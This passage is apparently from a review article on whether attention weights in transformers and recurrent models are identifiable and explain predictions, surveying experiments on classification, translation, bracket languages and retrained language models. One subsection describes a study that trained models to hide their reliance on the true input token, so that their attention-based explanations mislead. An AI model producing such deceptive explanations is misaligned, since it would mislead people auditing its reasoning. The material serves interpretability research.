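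The Wasserstein distances are probably so small because the calculation ignored which token each weight belongs to. In another test, Naim and Asher compared each row of weights with the same row after replacing every weight w with 1 − w. If the calculation treats the rows as unordered lists of numbers, the distance for a text of n tokens should be about 1 − 2/n. For the average text lengths, this gives 0.99 for IMDB, 0.94 for AG News, 0.89 for SST and 0.98 for 20 Newsgroups. The reported distances are 0.98, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.97.

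A distance of this kind is zero between (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), even though they favour different tokens. It also shrinks as texts get longer. For two rows of non-negative weights, it can't exceed 2/n, which is about 0.011 for a review of 179 tokens, so an average of 0.0047 is not negligible.

There was no reason to expect the projected weights to coincide. Two rows have the same efficient attention only if they produce the same average from the same hidden states. The adversary had its own hidden states and only had to match the predictions. In the example with the hidden states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the rows (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give the same prediction, but the projection changes neither, because each is the only solution for its average.

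Projecting with the tokens' individual scores (0, 1 and 2) would make the two rows equal, but the result would contain no information beyond the prediction and those scores.

Naim and Asher also used the rows of 1 − w to show that different efficient attention leads to different predictions. The predictions changed by a Wasserstein distance of 0.06 to 0.18. But the entries of each row sum to n − 1 instead of 1, so the total weight for a typical IMDB review increased from 1 to 178. The change in predictions is therefore weak evidence about what happens when weight only moves between tokens.

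### How reviews of 2026 judge the dispute

Recent reviews treat the question as open. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) calls the difference between attention as a mechanism and attention as an explanation an active research question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the debate unsettled and concludes that attention is at best a partial measure of how much each input feature matters.

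*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* states more confidently that researchers have reached a resolution by treating attention weights as a partial signal that needs testing by causal intervention, such as removing a head. It credits Wiegreffe and Pinter with separating plausible from faithful explanations and arguing that such interventions are necessary. They did discuss the distinction, drawing on earlier writers, but they argued for their own four tests rather than for removing heads.

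*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a study of systems that detect fake speech, describes Jain and Wallace's claim as "refined rather than overturned", which seems a fair description of the evidence from classifiers. The study also compared attention weights with the effect of interventions on the model. It found a correlation of 0.62 for one type of attack and a statistically insignificant correlation of −0.28 for another, although the weights were numerically stable in both cases.

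*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the early studies mostly tested encoder models on classification, and it examines the same question in models that generate text. This matters for uniqueness because a language model predicts a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which can constrain the attention weights far more than a classifier's single score does.

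## Evidence from translation, language modelling and synthetic tasks

A translation or language model with a 1,000-word vocabulary predicts 1,000 probabilities, 999 of them independent, which is enough in principle to determine the attention weights on a 32-token sentence. Most experiments test this only indirectly because they measure how often the model's top choice is right, which depends on far less than the full list of probabilities.

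### Sentence pairs and translation

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued that the dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions relied too much on tasks with a single text. They trained recurrent networks to classify single texts, to judge pairs of texts and to translate from English to German. In some models, they fixed every attention weight at 1/n from the start of training. In others, they trained the weights normally, then made them uniform or shuffled them for testing. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in these tasks, so the scores are out of date. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the last two rows, which give BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

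| Task | Learned weights | Uniform from the start | Uniform only in testing | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 66.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| bAbI (questions with one supporting fact) | 96.1 | 51.7 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| Multi30k (translating captions) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
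| News Commentary (translating news) | 12.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Much of the contrast between reviews and sentence pairs comes from how the models are built. On SNLI, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the first sentence's hidden states. The second sentence can affect the prediction only by changing the weights. With uniform weights, the second sentence has no effect, and accuracy is 33.9 percent, about what guessing among three labels would give. This design may also explain why a trained adversary in an earlier study failed to find different weights for natural language inference.

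The drop shows that the weights carry information the model needs, but not that they are unique. If the first sentence has 14 tokens, a prediction over three labels still leaves 11 of the 13 free numbers in its attention weights undetermined. Uniform, random and shuffled weights are only a few of the possible alternatives, so others may preserve the prediction even when these change it.

In the translation models, a uniform average still contains the whole source sentence, and the decoder also receives the words it has already produced. Models trained with uniform weights therefore kept two thirds of the BLEU score on captions and just under a third on news. Making the weights uniform only after training ruined the translations, since the rest of the model had been trained on different averages.

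Vashishth and colleagues explain the results differently. They argue that when the weights depend only on the text being averaged, attention is just a gate that scales each word up or down, so it does not reflect the model's reasoning. That doesn't follow, because how the gate scales each word is part of how the model reaches its prediction. Their manual check of 200 examples per task, half of them with shuffled weights, is more convincing. On IMDB, 91 percent of the predictions were correct with the original weights and 84 percent with shuffled ones. On bAbI, the figures were 98 and 24 percent.

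They also shuffled the weights in transformers, adding one layer at a time, and performance dropped on single texts too. But shuffling several layers gives the later ones vectors unlike any they received in training, so the drop is weak evidence about whether other, better-chosen weights could have produced the same output.

### Moving attention away from the right word

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* includes a more demanding test, which also used recurrent networks and is now also of historical interest. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to copy a sequence of up to 32 tokens, reverse it or swap neighbouring tokens. In these tasks, a single known input token determines each output token. A penalty during training discouraged the model from giving that input token any attention weight. For translation between English and German, they used alignment software to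 decide which source word each target word came from.

| Attention | Copying accuracy | Weight on the copied token | Translation BLEU | Weight on the aligned word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned normally | 99.9% | 98.8% | 24.4 | 20.6% |
| Weak penalty | 100.0% | 27.3% | 23.7 | 7.0% |
| Strong penalty | 92.9% | 0.02% | 20.6 | 1.1% |
| Uniform | 93.8% | 5.2% | 18.5 | 5.9% |
| None | 84.1% | 0% | 14.9 | 0% |

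On the reversal task, the strong penalty cut the attention weight on the correct token from 94.1 to 0.01 percent, but accuracy fell only from 100 to 99.8 percent. Anyone using those weights to identify each token's source would get almost all of them wrong.

The models could do this because a recurrent encoder passes information along the sequence before attention is applied. Some models put the weights one or two positions away from the right token, while others put all the weight on the first hidden state. Models that differed only in their random starting values learned different workarounds.

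The hidden states have at least 512 dimensions and the synthetic inputs have at most 32 tokens, so for any one of these models the weighted average generically determines the weights. These alternative weights are therefore not the kind described by the null-space theorem. As with the adversarially trained classifiers, the weights could change this much only because the encoder changed with them.

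### Training the same model many times

One can also compare the attention patterns of many copies of a model trained from different random starting values, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with eight classifiers, instead of manipulating a model. If the patterns differ, good task performance does not determine the attention weights, though each copy's weights may still be unique given its value vectors and outputs. If the patterns agree, this may be because training favours one solution among many.

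Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) used this design with bracket languages in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. In these languages, every opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type, in the right order, so the only closing bracket allowed after "( [ ]" is ")". The textbook method keeps a list of the brackets still open, called a stack, and removes the latest one when it closes. Earlier work had found attention heads that seemed to do this by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket.

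The transformers had two layers with one head each and learned from strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. All predicted the closing bracket with at least 97 percent accuracy, but their second-layer attention typically didn't look like a stack. Wen and colleagues measured the difference between two attention patterns by adding the squared differences between their weights. By this measure, the single rows (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) differ by 0.24. For whole patterns on one test string, the average difference over 40 random initialisations was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

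Two sharply focused attention patterns could differ by far more than the baseline of 2.85, since two rows that put all their weight on different tokens already differ by 2. Still, models that do the task almost equally well can clearly attend to different brackets.

### Why many patterns solve the bracket task

Wen and colleagues proved that when the first layer's output for each bracket depends only on its type and nesting depth, the contributions of a matched pair's two brackets must cancel in the second layer. A matched pair has no effect on which brackets may follow. If the contributions didn't cancel, inserting the same pair repeatedly would eventually make its contribution outweigh everything else, and the model could no longer identify which bracket was still open.

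Whether a matched pair of brackets cancels depends on both their attention weights and their values. If the weights are equal, the pair cancels when the opening bracket has value 1 and the closing bracket has value −1. If the closing bracket has three times the weight of the opening one, the pair cancels when the values are 3 and −1. The ratio of the two weights must be the same whichever token attends to them, but it can be any positive number, so uniform attention works too. Cancelling the matched pairs leaves only the open brackets, and the feed-forward network can pick out the deepest one. Wen and colleagues confirmed this by training models with uniform attention, which reached more than 99 percent accuracy.

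The theorem proves that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them all. When Wen and colleagues gave the model a first layer of the kind the theorem assumes, with one particular encoding of type and depth, the average difference between patterns fell from over 2 to 0.24. Changing the encoding or the learning rate still produced quite different patterns. So models trained from different random starting values varied least in the setting where the proof of many solutions applies directly.

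These results don't contradict the theorems on models that compute the same function, because these models compute different functions. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, accuracy was far from perfect, and it tended to be lower in models whose matched pairs cancelled less well. Even two models that handled every valid string correctly could respond differently to invalid strings, or to vectors that don't represent a bracket.

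### Many decompositions, one result

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, found nearly the opposite on a task that also has many solutions. Each token in their sequences depends on several groups of earlier positions, and some groups matter more than others. One head per group is enough, with each head averaging the tokens of its own group.

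The heads can also divide the work in other ways and make exactly the same predictions. As a simplified example, suppose the tokens are numbers and the score to predict is 5 times the last token plus 4 times the one before it. One head can copy the last token and multiply it by 5, while the other copies the earlier token and multiplies it by 4. Or one head can put weight 2/3 on the last token and 1/3 on the earlier one and multiply the average by 6, while the other uses weights 1/3 and 2/3 and multiplies by 3. The outputs then add up to 4 + 1 = 5 times the last token plus 2 + 2 = 4 times the earlier one.

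In this task, the two versions agree on every sequence the model can receive, not just on a training set. This does not contradict the whole-function theorems, which let token vectors vary in every direction. The ideal heads' scores depend only on position, and the position vectors are the same for every sequence, so the attention weights are fixed numbers. They can be redistributed between heads as long as the value matrices compensate.

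Yet training consistently arrived at the sparse version. In a model with three heads and 12 relevant positions, all three heads focused on the four most important positions after 60 steps. After 300 steps, one head had moved to the next four, and after 1,000 steps each head had its own group, though which head gets which group is arbitrary.

A mathematical analysis of a simpler regression task suggests why. A head that leaves the shared pattern could stop partway and split its attention between two positions. All such splits have the same loss, because the other heads can adjust their value matrices to give the same prediction. In the simplified equations, though, the small amount of attention left on other positions keeps pushing the head away from the old position until all its weight is on the new one. The training process, rather than the function being learned, therefore determines where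 the head attends.

Yüksel and colleagues note that when the groups of positions overlap, there can be several sparse solutions, and the starting values can influence which one the model reaches. Training gives consistent results in some other simple tasks. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports that transformers that learn regression from examples in the input develop the same kinds of heads from different starting values.

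So someone who knows how a model was trained may be able to predict its attention weights even when its outputs don't determine them. But the bracket models show that this can't be assumed.

### Retrained language models

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to ordinary text. They trained 26 kinds of small GPT-style model, making 50 copies of each kind with two, four or eight layers and five copies of each kind the size of GPT-2 small. They compared each head in one copy with the heads in the same layer of every other copy to find the most similar one, measuring similarity by the cosine between attention matrices, which is 1 for identical patterns.

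In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. The vectors (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) also have a cosine similarity of about 0.70, so even the best match can suggest that a different token matters most. Allowing heads to match across layers raised the scores only slightly.

Similarity also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Part of that fall may be an artefact of the causal mask, which makes the first token give itself a weight of 1, so its row agrees perfectly in every head. That row is one of five in the shortest prompts but only one of 50 in the longest.

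The null space can't explain such differences in the GPT-2-sized models, because 50 tokens is below the limit for their heads of size 64. The copies have different parameters and only roughly the same predictions, and their heads compute different things. Replacing the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which keeps the parameters smaller, made attention patterns considerably more similar in the deeper models and left the prediction error almost unchanged. How reproducible a pattern is therefore depends partly on training choices that barely affect performance.

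Bali and colleagues also report that the vectors passed between layers are more stable than the heads, which fits the idea that different sets of heads can jointly produce the same result. However, their similarity measure for these vectors ignores rotations, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those for the heads.

Some kinds of attention head recur across copies of a model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads that attend to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps in every copy of the Pythia language models it studied, but in different layers.

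### Fixing or shifting the weights of trained models

Language models can often work without attention weights computed from the input text. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention weights of selected heads with averages over sample texts, so that the weights depended only on token positions. The value vectors still came from the input text. In Qwen3-4B, replacing the weights in 10 percent of the heads without further training lowered accuracy on five tasks by an average of 0.37 points.

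This is less surprising than it may sound, because the replaced heads were chosen for having weights that already varied little between texts. In a model with 124 million parameters, replacing a quarter of the heads halfway through training raised perplexity by 0.77 percent, and choosing the heads at random nearly doubled that increase. Replacing the same share after training raised perplexity by about 8 percent. As in the translation experiments, imposed weights harm a model much less if it can adapt to them through further training. With that training, random positional patterns worked almost as well as the averages, at least when no more than a quarter of the heads were replaced.

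*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* instead kept the weights dependent on the text but shifted them towards function words and punctuation. It added up to 2 to these tokens' scores in every head, which multiplies their weights by up to about 7 before normalisation. The change had no measurable effect on predictions in GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model, mixed effects in OPT-1.3B, and possibly harmful effects in the larger Llama model.

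The null results are not strong evidence that very different weights would work as well. At the strongest setting, the average weight on function words five tokens back rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller Llama model. The study didn't measure how much the weights changed at the longer distances where it tested for effects, and it used only two random seeds for each Llama model.

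In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024), a student vision transformer copies a trained teacher's attention maps and learns all its other activations from scratch. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the method does not work with every teacher. These experiments test how useful a teacher's attention weights are to a new model, but not whether the teacher could have used different weights.

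No published experiment on a large language model or vision transformer seems to test identifiability directly, by constructing other attention weights with the same head output and measuring how far they can differ. A similar experiment exists for steering vectors, which people add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tried 50 random perpendicular directions for each of five traits in a Qwen and a Llama model, and found that adding them to the steering vector usually made little difference to the trait.

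For attention weights, a test of this kind would ideally search only among alternative weights that the model can produce. Head ablation, the main method in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, can't replace such a test. Ablation, as described in that review, sets a head's output to zero or to an average. This can show that the model depends on the head, but not whether other weights would have given the same output.
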